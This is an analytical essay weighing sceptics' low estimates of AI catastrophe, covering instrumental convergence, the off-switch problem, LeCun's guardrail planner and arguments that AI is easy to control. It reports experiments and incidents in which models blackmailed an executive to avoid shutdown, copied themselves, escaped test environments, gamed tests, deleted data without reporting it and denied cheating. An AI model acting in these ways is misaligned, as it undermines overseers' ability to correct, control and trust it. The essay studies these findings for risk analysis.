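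Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme version of the calculation. If ten safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time and are independent, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the risk stays at 10 percent. Dung and Mai then compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave safely with seven general conditions under which they might fail, including sudden jumps in capability and developers' unwillingness to pay for safety. They tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share ways of failing, though with notable variation. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't estimate the correlation between failures, but it makes full independence hard to believe.

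Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer even when the barriers are connected, provided each probability assumes that the earlier barriers have failed. The second number has to be the chance that engineers lose control of an AI system given that it seeks power, and the third has to assume both. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes four ways humanity might survive. Technical obstacles might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. Failing both, the goals of powerful AI systems might keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. If each has a 90 percent chance of working after the previous ones have failed, the risk is 0.1⁴, or 0.01 percent. At 50 percent each, it is 6.25 percent.

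It is hard to remain 90 percent confident in each successive barrier. By the fourth, no scientific obstacle has stopped the technology, politics has failed, and extremely powerful systems have the goal of destroying humanity. People in that position would know they had been wrong three times about how the technology and their own institutions work. It seems strange to be as confident in the last barrier at that point as in the first one today. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) makes the related argument that dependence between this model's layers makes the risk higher than it first appears to someone with no idea which outcome is likelier.

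Dung, replying to Cappelen and colleagues, argues that their method is likely to overstate the risk because people may also overlook ways to survive. For example, many powerful AI systems might hold one another in check even if humans could no longer control any of them.

### Splitting the road to catastrophe into stages

Sceptics can also multiply the steps that lead to catastrophe instead of the barriers that prevent it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, do this with four probabilities. The first, p₁, is the chance that AI capable of all the essential thinking in an economy arrives within some period. Given that it arrives, p₂ is the chance that it takes over the important decisions, and p₃ is the chance that an AI in charge has goals that conflict with human flourishing. If its goals start out well, p₄ is the chance that nobody can correct them when they later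 go wrong. Catastrophe can come from bad goals at the start or from good goals that go bad, so

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

To match the "<0.01%" listed for LeCun, they set p₁ to 0.5 and the other three inputs to 0.01. Each of the two routes then contributes about 0.005 percent. For a group of superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions, they set one input to 0.2 and the other three to 0.1, which gives 0.38 percent. They stress that these inputs are their own illustrations and should not be attributed to the people listed. With all four inputs at 0.5, the formula gives 19 percent.

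The LeCun row shows how much confidence a near-zero estimate requires. In that row, advanced AI has an even chance of arriving, so the estimate is low almost entirely because of three separate 99 percent judgments. The judgment about goals is the hardest to accept. Someone who was 99 percent sure that AI wouldn't take over, and then saw it do so, should suspect that something had gone badly wrong. If p₃ rises to 0.5 for that reason and the other inputs stay the same, the estimate becomes 0.25 percent, 25 times higher. However, the model also counts takeovers that happen because companies hand decisions to AI to save money, and an AI that gained control that way might well have good goals. A p₃ of 0.5 may therefore be too high, but 0.01 still needs to be justified.

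Critics of this method say that splitting a claim into stages makes it look less likely than it is, because people are reluctant to call any uncertain step nearly certain. If a cautious person never goes above 80 percent for any stage, a story told in five stages gets at most 33 percent, and the same story gets at most 11 percent in ten stages and about 1 percent in twenty. Carlsmith, who multiplied the probabilities of premises to reach his own estimate, lists this bias and a second one, which is that people fail to properly imagine what they would believe if the earlier steps had come true. To counter the effect of splitting, and possibly the failure of imagination too, he restated the argument with fewer premises. He also gave versions that ask how likely things are to go well, in case the negative wording was affecting the answers. In 2022, he put the risk of an existential catastrophe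 from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10 percent.

Carlsmith also defends the method on the grounds that a single overall guess can hide how many things have to happen. This is fair, and the bias explains little of the LeCun row, which has only four stages and gets its low total from its values of 0.01. A more serious problem for sceptics is that catastrophe might happen without all of the listed premises being true, so the product for one route is a lower bound on the total risk. As Dung argues, multiplying the probabilities that each known way to survive fails gives an upper bound, and a good estimate should use both. Anyone who claims that the risk is tiny needs the upper bound, because showing that one route to catastrophe is unlikely doesn't rule out the others.

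### LeCun's asteroid

If LeCun meant his comparison with an asteroid literally, it is a much stronger claim than the 0.01 percent given in the lists. Ord has put the risk of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about one in a million per century. Ord and colleagues earlier cited an expert estimate of roughly one in a billion per year for large impacts, or one in ten million per century. The 0.01 percent figure is 100 times the first estimate and 1,000 times the second.

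If someone would put the risk at 5 percent were their argument wrong, an estimate of one in a million requires that the argument have less than a one in 50,000 chance of being wrong. Astronomers can defend estimates this low for impacts because they can count craters and track orbits. Even if they had miscounted, humanity's survival through about 2,000 centuries of impacts would still suggest that the risk in any one century is small. There is no comparable record for machines smarter than people.

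LeCun gave no time horizon, so his comparison could be very weak. If the chance of a large asteroid impact is one in a billion per year, the chance of at least one in the next billion years is 63 percent. He presumably had something like a century in mind, in which case he was claiming to know about as much about future AI as astronomers know about asteroids.

### What one chance in ten thousand is worth

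With about 8 billion people alive, even a 0.01 percent chance of killing everyone amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. At 1 percent the figure is 80 million, and at one in a million it is 8,000. Ord and colleagues made the same calculation for the Large Hadron Collider and pointed out that it leaves out all future generations. The calculation applies only to extinction, since a permanent loss of control over AI might not kill anyone.

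Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, concludes that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers thought the real figure was about 1 in 100. For AI he suggests a much stricter standard, based on commercial aviation. With around 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly one in ten million per flight, which he treats as a very crude ceiling on an acceptable risk to the whole species. The lists' figure for LeCun, who often compares AI with jets, is 1,000 times higher than that ceiling. The two aren't quite comparable, because Price's figure is per flight and LeCun's has no stated period.

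Choosing a policy takes more than an estimate of expected deaths. If removing the whole risk would save an expected 800,000 lives, a policy that removes a tenth of it would save 80,000, and a sceptic can reasonably ask whether the same effort would save more people from malaria. Slowing AI down may also cause deaths if it delays new medicines.

The best-known objection to acting on tiny probabilities is a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers to kill a trillion people. You don't believe him, but if you multiply the deaths by even a minute probability that he is telling the truth, the expected harm of refusing outweighs the loss of your wallet. If you still hesitate, he can raise the number of victims. Anyone who always follows expected values can therefore be exploited by whoever tells the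 most extravagant story, and some sceptics think that warnings about AI work this way.

Price accepts that the objection is reasonable in general, but says it is irrelevant to AI because experts give probabilities that are far from tiny. This reply is effective against someone who trusts those experts, but it begs the question against LeCun, who thinks they are wrong.

A better reply is that the mugger's threat is worthless because he offers no mechanism, and paying him seems about as likely to cause a disaster as refusing. Ord and colleagues make a similar point about the fear that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Not dropping it might do so just as easily, so the two possibilities cancel out. By contrast, people have described mechanisms for AI catastrophe in detail, and researchers can test parts of them.

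A 0.01 percent chance is also much larger than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging. Drivers wear seat belts on short trips, where the chance of dying is far below one in 10,000, and nobody thinks this is a mistake. The objection has more force at much lower probabilities. Someone with good grounds for a one in a billion chance that AI kills everyone would calculate about eight expected deaths, and could sensibly spend the money on something else.

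## Would an AI seek power if nobody gave it that drive?

LeCun and Pinker both argue that AI will not try to take over because it will not want to. If they are right, much of the rest of the debate is irrelevant, since there would be no rebellious AI to control or switch off.

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador set out the argument in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. It has four steps:

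1. Humans want to dominate because natural selection gave them that drive. Intelligence alone doesn't produce it.
2. Natural selection did not make AI.
3. So an AI will have no drive to dominate, or even to survive, unless somebody builds one in.
4. Nobody will.

### Elephants, eagles and conquistadors

Zador and LeCun support the first step by comparing species. Elephants are among the most intelligent animals, yet female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Orangutans are also intelligent and live mostly alone. Zador and LeCun conclude that the urge to dominate is linked to testosterone more than to intelligence. Intelligence, like horns, can help an animal get its way, but it doesn't create the desire to dominate.

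Pinker makes the same point in *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science article he adapted from *Enlightenment Now*. Jets fly better than eagles, he writes, but nobody worries that they will swoop down and seize cattle. He argues that humans combine reasoning with a drive to beat rivals because evolution is competitive, but that a designed system could just as easily be altruistic. He adds that there is no law that intelligent agents "must turn into ruthless conquistadors". The introduction to his essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes him blaming AI takeover stories on "a parochial alpha-male psychology". According to Mogg's *AI 'godfather' says fears of existential threat are overblown*, LeCun similarly told the BBC that the idea of an AI takeover is "a projection of human nature on machines".

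Many people who worry about AI accept this first step. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the worry widely known, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Humans also do most of their damage to other species without wanting to dominate them, as when a farmer who wants more land drains a wetland where frogs live.

The third step is weaker, because it doesn't follow from the first two. Alex Turner, who has studied power-seeking mathematically, points out in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that just because evolution can produce a survival instinct doesn't mean nothing else can. Rain makes streets wet, but so can a burst pipe. Turner does credit Zador and LeCun with one good question: since people choose what an AI aims for, why would they choose an aim that rewards the pursuit of power?

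### The robot that fetches coffee

The usual answer is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself, keep its goal unchanged and acquire resources, unless its designers took care to prevent this. Bostrom later named the thesis.

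Stuart Russell raised the thesis with LeCun when LeCun shared the 2019 article on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell described a simple mathematical model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

Suppose the reward for success is 1, the robot always succeeds if it stays on, and the human switches it off with probability q. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected reward is 1 − q. If it presses the button, its expected reward is 1. Pressing is better for every q above zero, even one in a billion. The robot needs only a goal and enough competence to see what might get in the way; it has no hatred or survival instinct, and nobody gave it a wish for power.

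Zador objected that killing people is risky because other people would retaliate. If r is the chance that they stop the robot after it presses the button, then pressing is worth 1 − r, and the robot presses only if r is smaller than q. This gives a weak robot a good reason not to press, but r should shrink as robots become more capable, so the threat of retaliation is least likely to deter the systems that people worry about most.

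Zador also argued that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone, because it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that we should avoid this too. If nobody could switch the robot off, humans might permanently lose control.

LeCun's main reply was that no competent designer would leave out the safeguards. He compared doing so to building a car without brakes, which is possible but stupid. The toy model supports him on this. If the robot receives a penalty of c for harming the human, pressing is worth 1 − c, and the robot leaves the human alone whenever c is larger than q. A penalty equal to the value of the coffee is enough for any q below 1.

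Outside the model, the designer has to penalise every harmful shortcut, including those that nobody has thought of. Russell pointed out that Facebook had once built its platform to maximise clicks and later had to stop, because clicks were the wrong objective. LeCun replied that nobody can foresee every effect of an objective, so people must be able to update it, as Facebook did. The two agreed that designers will make mistakes, but disagreed about whether people could still correct those mistakes in a very powerful system.

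### Must a goal lead to a grab for power?

LeCun also argued that a limited goal creates only a limited reason to survive. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to stay on. This argument works well for errands, though Russell's robot does its harm before the coffee arrives. It works less well for open-ended jobs, which companies will want AI to do. Elliot Olds, another participant in the debate, gave the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible in the stock market, for which more time and resources would always be useful.

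He also claimed that instrumental goals are much weaker motives than built-in ones, and cited the orangutan, which could presumably gain from dominating others but doesn't try. Human behaviour suggests otherwise, since hardly anyone is born wanting money, yet people work for it most of their lives.

Melanie Mitchell rejects the picture of a single-minded agent altogether. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), she says that a person asked to fetch coffee doesn't start accumulating all the world's resources or making sure nobody can stop them. This is true, and it shows that an intelligent agent need not behave in extreme ways. But a person fetching coffee also wants to keep their friends, stay out of prison and be home for dinner, and would feel terrible about hurting anyone. Mitchell's example is reassuring about AI systems that have a similar mixture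 of motives, but people disagree about whether AI systems will have one.

Arepo (2026) goes further in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, arguing that the thesis has never been clearly defined, perhaps can't be, and on its best reading is a poor model of how AI systems behave. The thesis assumes that an AI must optimise to achieve its goals reliably, and its warnings are about what an optimiser would do. If real systems follow habits and instructions without searching for the best way to reach a goal, the theorem about the coffee robot is correct but has little to do with them.

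This is the best of the sceptics' replies, and Turner partly agrees with it. He thinks both sides of the 2019 debate should have been arguing about how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy, or that an AI learns to seek power, given the world it acts in and the objectives it might have. It is too strong to say that an AI would seek power whatever its goal, or that it would do so only if somebody designed it that way. But a moderate answer still weakens the case for a near-zero estimate. If a tenth of plausible objectives led a capable AI to seek power, instrumental convergence would be a serious danger even though it would not hold as a general law.

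The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, whom Quanta Magazine also interviewed, raises a more radical objection. He thinks that caring about survival requires something like a body, with parts that depend on one another and fall apart unless the system keeps itself going. Current language models have nothing like this, since nothing a chatbot writes affects whether it continues to exist. On this view, survival has to be a system's most basic concern, and a system can't come to care about it as a means to some other goal.

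Even if Di Paolo is right about what it takes to care, a system can defend something well without caring about it, as a chess program does with its king. Mitchell herself warns that AI systems with access to a bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

### Pinker and Alexander

In Popular Science, Pinker also argues that scenarios such as the paperclip maximiser are self-refuting. The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, so it turns everything, including people, into them. Such scenarios require humans clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge untested, and an AI clever enough to rearrange matter but too stupid to understand what people meant. He writes that the ability to balance conflicting goals is intelligence, and so is the ability to work out what a speaker intends.

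Recent language models support Pinker's view to some extent, since they usually interpret requests sensibly, such as taking "kill the light" to mean turning it off. But an AI can understand what people want without wanting it too, just as a con artist can understand what a victim wants. Pinker's first argument was that intelligence doesn't supply goals, so he can't rely on intelligence to supply the right ones.

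Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* complained that Pinker had argued about AI for years without showing that he knew of instrumental convergence, and they quoted his line about a tool developing "an alpha-male lust for domination". This is a little unfair, because he had already considered harm without malice in 2018, when he discussed an AI that floods a town while following an order to maintain the water level behind a dam. He thought that testing and common sense would prevent such harm.

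The dispute intensified in September 2026, when the blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined and repeated that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximiser. Alexander replied on 6 October. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical review of the exchange, summarises Alexander as holding that a machine can have goals beyond what its builders intended.

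In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) observes that the AI models best at translating are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without anyone training those skills specifically. He uses this to defend the idea of general intelligence, but it also undermines the assumption that an AI contains only what its makers chose to put in. If AIs can develop abilities nobody planned, they might also develop unplanned tendencies, such as seeking power.

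*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with the ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In that ending, an AI covers the land with factories and solar panels, decides the remaining humans are "too much of an impediment", and kills them with biological weapons. Pinker evidently finds this absurd, and it may be very unlikely. But the AI in the story has no desire to dominate. It treats people much as the farmer treats the frogs, so the argument about alpha males doesn't apply to it.

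### Drives that nobody planned

Zador and LeCun wrote as if people decide what an AI wants and then build it. In 2019 LeCun could still say that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because engineers trained systems in advance and the systems had no way of departing from their task. Today's agents carry out long plans on real computers, and their developers train a network and then find out how it behaves, rather than writing its motives line by line.

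Imitation is one way an AI could acquire a drive for power. A language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of human writing. The people who wrote it wanted to live, feared death and competed for status, and some wrote stories about computers that refuse to be switched off. *The Selfish Machine* describes the optimists' view that humans may have to fear evolved intelligence from distant galaxies, but not intelligence of their own creation. A model trained on human text falls somewhere between the two, because it learned from people shaped by evolution even though it didn't evolve itself.

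A model can copy the way people write about survival without acquiring their instincts. Quanta Magazine gives the example of GPT-4, which told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment and needed help with a test meant to keep out bots. The researchers had given it a false name and told it to hire someone. The excuse was a likely continuation because the internet is full of blind people's complaints about such tests. The lie deceived the worker, but telling it didn't require a desire to deceive.

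The other way is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. If an AI completes more tasks when it gets round obstacles, keeps extra access or avoids interruption, training can strengthen those habits without any developer asking for them. But Turner warns against assuming that a system trained on a reward will want that reward. Turner compares rewards to a chisel that shapes the network's internal circuits one example at a time. A robot rewarded for fetching coffee might end up caring about coffee, obedience, or something with no simple name. This weakens Russell's argument, since the trained robot may not be maximising anything, and weakens LeCun's just as much, since the designer no longer decides what the robot wants.

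### What the experiments found

Geoffrey Hinton thinks AI systems have already come to "want to survive like we do." In a July 2025 lecture, he drew this conclusion after describing a chatbot that learned it was about to be replaced and copied itself to another server.

Quanta Magazine looked up the transcripts of a test of this kind by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour. The researchers had told the chatbot to advance renewable energy "at all cost" and that "nothing else matters". They then showed it a company email explaining that the chatbot's replacement would drop this goal. The email also described how the chatbot could copy itself.

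The test is poor evidence for Hinton's conclusion because the chatbot was following forceful instructions. It is better evidence for Russell's, because the researchers gave the system a goal and no instinct for survival, and it protected itself to serve the goal. But they also told it that "nothing else matters," which meant ignoring every other value that might have held it back, so the test shows little about how a model behaves under ordinary instructions.

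*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), from Anthropic, reports a larger experiment that put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm. In the main version, each model had the goal of promoting American competitiveness. It then read that the firm was changing direction and that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Some models still did so when the researchers removed the goal conflict and left only the threat of replacement.

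This scenario was contrived too. The researchers left the model few other ways to avoid being shut down and placed evidence of the affair where it would find it. Real inboxes rarely contain such leverage. Perhaps the models recognised the scenario as fiction and acted out a role. But Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in only 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that it was a test. A model's statements may not reflect what it has concluded, but if it had only been acting, it would probably have used blackmail more often when it said the situation was a test.

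The experiment shows that a self-protective strategy can appear in systems whose developers were trying to make them harmless, which is hard to reconcile with the third step of Zador and LeCun's argument. We can't infer from it how often a deployed AI would act this way.

The objection about fictional companies doesn't apply to real incidents. *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology* (Page, 2026) cites the OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as proof that misaligned AI is already a practical problem. Arepo criticises attempts to explain the attack by instrumental convergence. That caution seems right, because an agent can break into a computer without any lasting interest in power. But the agents did use means that nobody wanted them to use, without anyone first giving them a desire for power.

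### How sure "nobody will" has to be

A near-zero estimate depends on the last two steps, specifically on the claim that no sufficiently powerful AI will come to seek power, whether by design or by accident. Being certain of the first two steps is not enough to justify the estimate.

The arithmetic is the same as for a flawed argument. If a powerful AI that seeks power has an even chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of one appearing has to be below 2 percent for a near-zero estimate, and below one in 5,000 for the "<0.01%" in the lists. In the 2019 debate, Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem of mistaken goals, while Russell was not. Assuming the same even chance, 99.9 percent leaves a risk of 0.05 percent, which is near zero but five times the figure in the lists.

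"Nobody" also has to include every developer. If 50 developers each had a 99.9 percent chance of never producing a power-seeking system, and their failures were independent, there would be about a 4.9 percent chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) that at least one of them would produce one. Developers use similar methods, so their failures would probably cluster and the true figure would be lower. But the calculation covers only accidents. Bengio was also worried about a single person who releases a dangerous AI out of stupidity or greed, and LeCun's question about why anyone would be so stupid doesn't apply to someone who does it on purpose.

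The evidence from trained systems doesn't support 99.9 percent confidence that power-seeking won't arise. A sceptic who is 90 percent confident can reach a near-zero estimate only by also putting the chance that a power-seeking AI would cause a catastrophe below 10 percent. That requires good reasons to think engineers could control such a system or people would stop it in time.

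## Can AI be designed so that it stays under control?

LeCun argues that AI will lack a drive for power, and he also thinks engineers can build AI that is unable to choose a harmful plan. He has published a design for such a system, and he considers making it safe to be ordinary engineering, like making aircraft engines safe.

### A planner with guardrails

LeCun set out the design in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and later named it objective-driven AI. A world model predicts what will happen after each possible action. Cost functions score each predicted outcome, with higher scores for worse outcomes. A planner then searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost.

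One of the costs measures how far the system is from finishing its task. The others are guardrails, which measure harm and which the system can't alter. Call the present situation s₀ and the planned actions a₀, a₁ and so on up to aₙ₋₁. The world model f predicts each situation from the one before:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

The planner looks for the actions that minimise

T(sₙ) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(sₙ)

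where T is the task cost at the end of the plan and G is the guardrail cost at each step. The system carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again.

Suppose Russell's coffee robot finds someone standing in the kitchen doorway. Waiting for them to move carries a penalty of 30, because the coffee arrives late. Pushing past carries a penalty of only 10 for lateness but another 1,000 for the likely injury, so the robot waits. The guardrail applies to the predicted injury, so the robot rejects the second plan before anyone gets hurt.

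This is an advantage over how developers make chatbots safe. A chatbot learns from examples to refuse harmful requests, and it may fail on a request unlike those examples. An objective-driven system would check every plan against the guardrails, however the user worded the request.

But hardly anyone uses AI of this kind. LeCun's company is still developing it, while the agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell are built around language models, which LeCun considers a dead end for reaching human-level AI. His assurance about guardrails therefore applies to a system that might exist one day. For today's systems, he has to rely on their never becoming powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and he would have to be almost certain of that to reach the 0.01 percent in the lists.

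### What the guardrails would have to measure

Some guardrails are easy to specify. A household robot shouldn't swing an arm holding a knife while somebody is within reach, and engineers can define "arm", "knife" and "within reach" well enough. It is much harder to specify guardrails against misleading voters, or against leaving humans formally in charge of decisions they no longer understand.

The world model makes this harder because it represents a situation as a long list of learned numbers, none of which is labelled "a person is suffering". Engineers would probably have to train another network to recognise suffering from examples. The system couldn't change the resulting guardrail, but the guardrail would still be a learned judgment that could be wrong in unfamiliar cases. People would need to be able to update a badly written guardrail, as LeCun told Russell they must with any objective,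 and the planner would have to allow the change.

Even a well-written guardrail depends on the world model's predictions. Suppose the model wrongly predicts "no harm" for only one in 10,000 harmful plans. If the planner considers 10,000 harmful plans that would finish the job faster than any safe one, and the errors are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them looks harmless. In that case the planner will choose a harmful plan, because it looks like the fastest safe one. With 100,000 such plans, at least one such error is almost certain. An engineer who tested the model on randomly chosen plans would find it 99.99 percent accurate and could still end up with a dangerous robot, since the planner doesn't choose at random.

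Engineers can reduce this problem by penalizing plans whose predicted outcomes are uncertain, or by making the planner search less widely. Both make the system less capable, though, and the penalty helps only if the world model assigns high uncertainty to predictions that are likely to be wrong.

Nobody has tested guardrails on a powerful objective-driven system, but language-model agents already show what can happen when a system tries to pass a check that stands in for what people want. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. These agents learned their habits in training and don't minimise an explicit score as LeCun's planner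 would, so the rate is weak evidence of how often his planner would cheat. However, a planner built to search for the lowest score has at least as strong an incentive to find the gaps in a check.

### Turbojets

LeCun made the aircraft comparison at a press event in Paris in June 2023, according to Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. He accepted that machines will eventually outsmart people. But asking how to make them safe now, he said, is like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented turbojets, which engineers later made extremely reliable. (He also mentioned off switches and said that people simply won't build a system they know to be unsafe, but those are claims about how people behave.)

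The analogy is a good answer to anyone who demands a finished safety plan today. No engineer in 1930 could have written the maintenance manual for a modern jet engine, but that was no reason to conclude that jets could never be safe.

But aviation became safe partly through crashes. In January 1954 a Comet, the first type of jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean, killing 35 people. The airline grounded its Comets, engineers fixed what they thought might be wrong, and flights resumed in March. About two weeks later a second Comet broke up, killing 21 more and showing that the fixes had missed the cause. Investigators then repeatedly pressurised a whole fuselage in a water tank and found that the metal was cracking from fatigue.

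Learning from failures works for aircraft because no crash can kill everyone. If engineers need to learn from n serious failures before a technology is safe, and each failure has a probability k of being irreversible, the chance of getting through all of them without catastrophe is (1 − k)ⁿ. With ten failures and a k of 1 percent, the risk of catastrophe is 9.6 percent. To keep it below 1 percent, k has to be about 0.1 percent or less.

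A sceptic can reply that AI failures will start small, so engineers can learn nearly everything they need from failures where k is practically zero. This fits *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that rejects the idea of a sudden leap in AI's power and argues that people will be better able to prepare for later stages once they are closer. The agents that hacked other companies' systems in 2026 gave developers a survivable warning, and LeCun thinks the developers mainly need to fix their test environments. The reply is convincing if progress is gradual and strong systems fail in the same ways as weak ones.

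Vaid's experiments suggest that even small failures can be hard to correct. Agents often copied a teammate's cheat even after seeing that a reviewer had rejected it. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen no earlier work. Engineers who fix one cheat may find that the agents have learned to cheat in general.

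### The case that AI is already easy to control

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope make an argument that doesn't depend on LeCun's design. In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", they argue that developers have more control over a neural network than people have over one another. Parents and employers can only reward, punish and persuade from the outside, whereas developers can read and change any number inside a network, choose everything it learns from and test it in thousands of situations. If they dislike the result, they can go back to an earlier copy and train it differently.

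Training also directly adjusts each of the network's internal connections in the direction that improves the result. Belrose and Pope think this makes a secret agenda unlikely to survive, because training would tend to remove circuits that don't help with the task. They also count jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its developer's rules, as evidence that AI is controllable, because a human has to cause the jailbreak and the model then does what that human wants.

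Pope and Belrose have argued at length that AI is easy to control. According to Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, they still put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 percent, which they call "a tail risk worth considering". That estimate is just above the near-zero range and 100 times the figure in the lists for LeCun.

Steven Byrnes is much more pessimistic. He points out that a person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and that millions of other thoughts don't erase it. He takes this as evidence that learning doesn't always remove hidden motives. Belrose found the comparison confusing, and maintains that the argument applies to any AI that developers optimise from the inside, whether or not it is a language model.

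Direct access to a network is less useful when developers don't know what to change. They can read all of its numbers without understanding what most of them do. Training also can't separate two motives that have always led to the same behaviour. If a human presses a thumbs-up button whenever they are happy with an answer, a model could learn to care about either the human's happiness or the button, with the same training record. The two motives would lead to different behaviour once the model could press the button itself.

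Samuel Marks, the Anthropic researcher who warned in 2026 of possible extinction within a few years, responded to Belrose and Pope's essay in a 2023 comment on Byrnes' post. He agreed that developers have real advantages, including access to a network's internals and control over its training. He was very optimistic about staying safe with language models that aren't much smarter than people. He worried about systems much smarter than the smartest humans, and couldn't tell whether Belrose and Pope meant to include such systems.

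Pope argues against the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which AI suddenly becomes much more capable and its behaviour stops matching human values. According to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, his criticism of the idea won a $50,000 essay prize in 2023. If he is right that there will be no such break, experience with today's models is good evidence about how more capable ones will behave.

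### How often current agents cheat

Both sides can cite measurements of recent models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

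| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models that anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

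The engineers have clearly made progress. Claude Opus 5.5 cheats less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. The test is small, but even the top of the newer model's confidence interval (1.2 to 7.8 percent) is well below the older model's rate. LeCun's analogy predicts this kind of progress, in which developers notice a fault and reduce it.

Yet even in the best result, the model cheated in one run in 125. If an agent cheated at that rate on every task, it would have a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. Most cheating does little harm, so this rate isn't comparable to the rate of plane crashes, but it is far from the reliability that people expect of an engine. The worst models cheat almost 80 times as often as the best, and a near-zero estimate has to account for the least careful developers too.

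Britain's AI Security Institute counted cheating separately, using an automated monitor to find cases where a model went outside the permitted scope of a test or broke an explicit rule. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. The institute treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

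Cheating on a test is far less serious than seizing power, but it may still be a warning. As Faisal notes, Anthropic found in August that models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has a financial interest in demand for such tests, but it pays for the public ones itself and publishes the data.

### Low risk from limited models

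The best recent evidence on why current models pose little risk comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards and alignment training. They thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment.

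The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but made no redactions.

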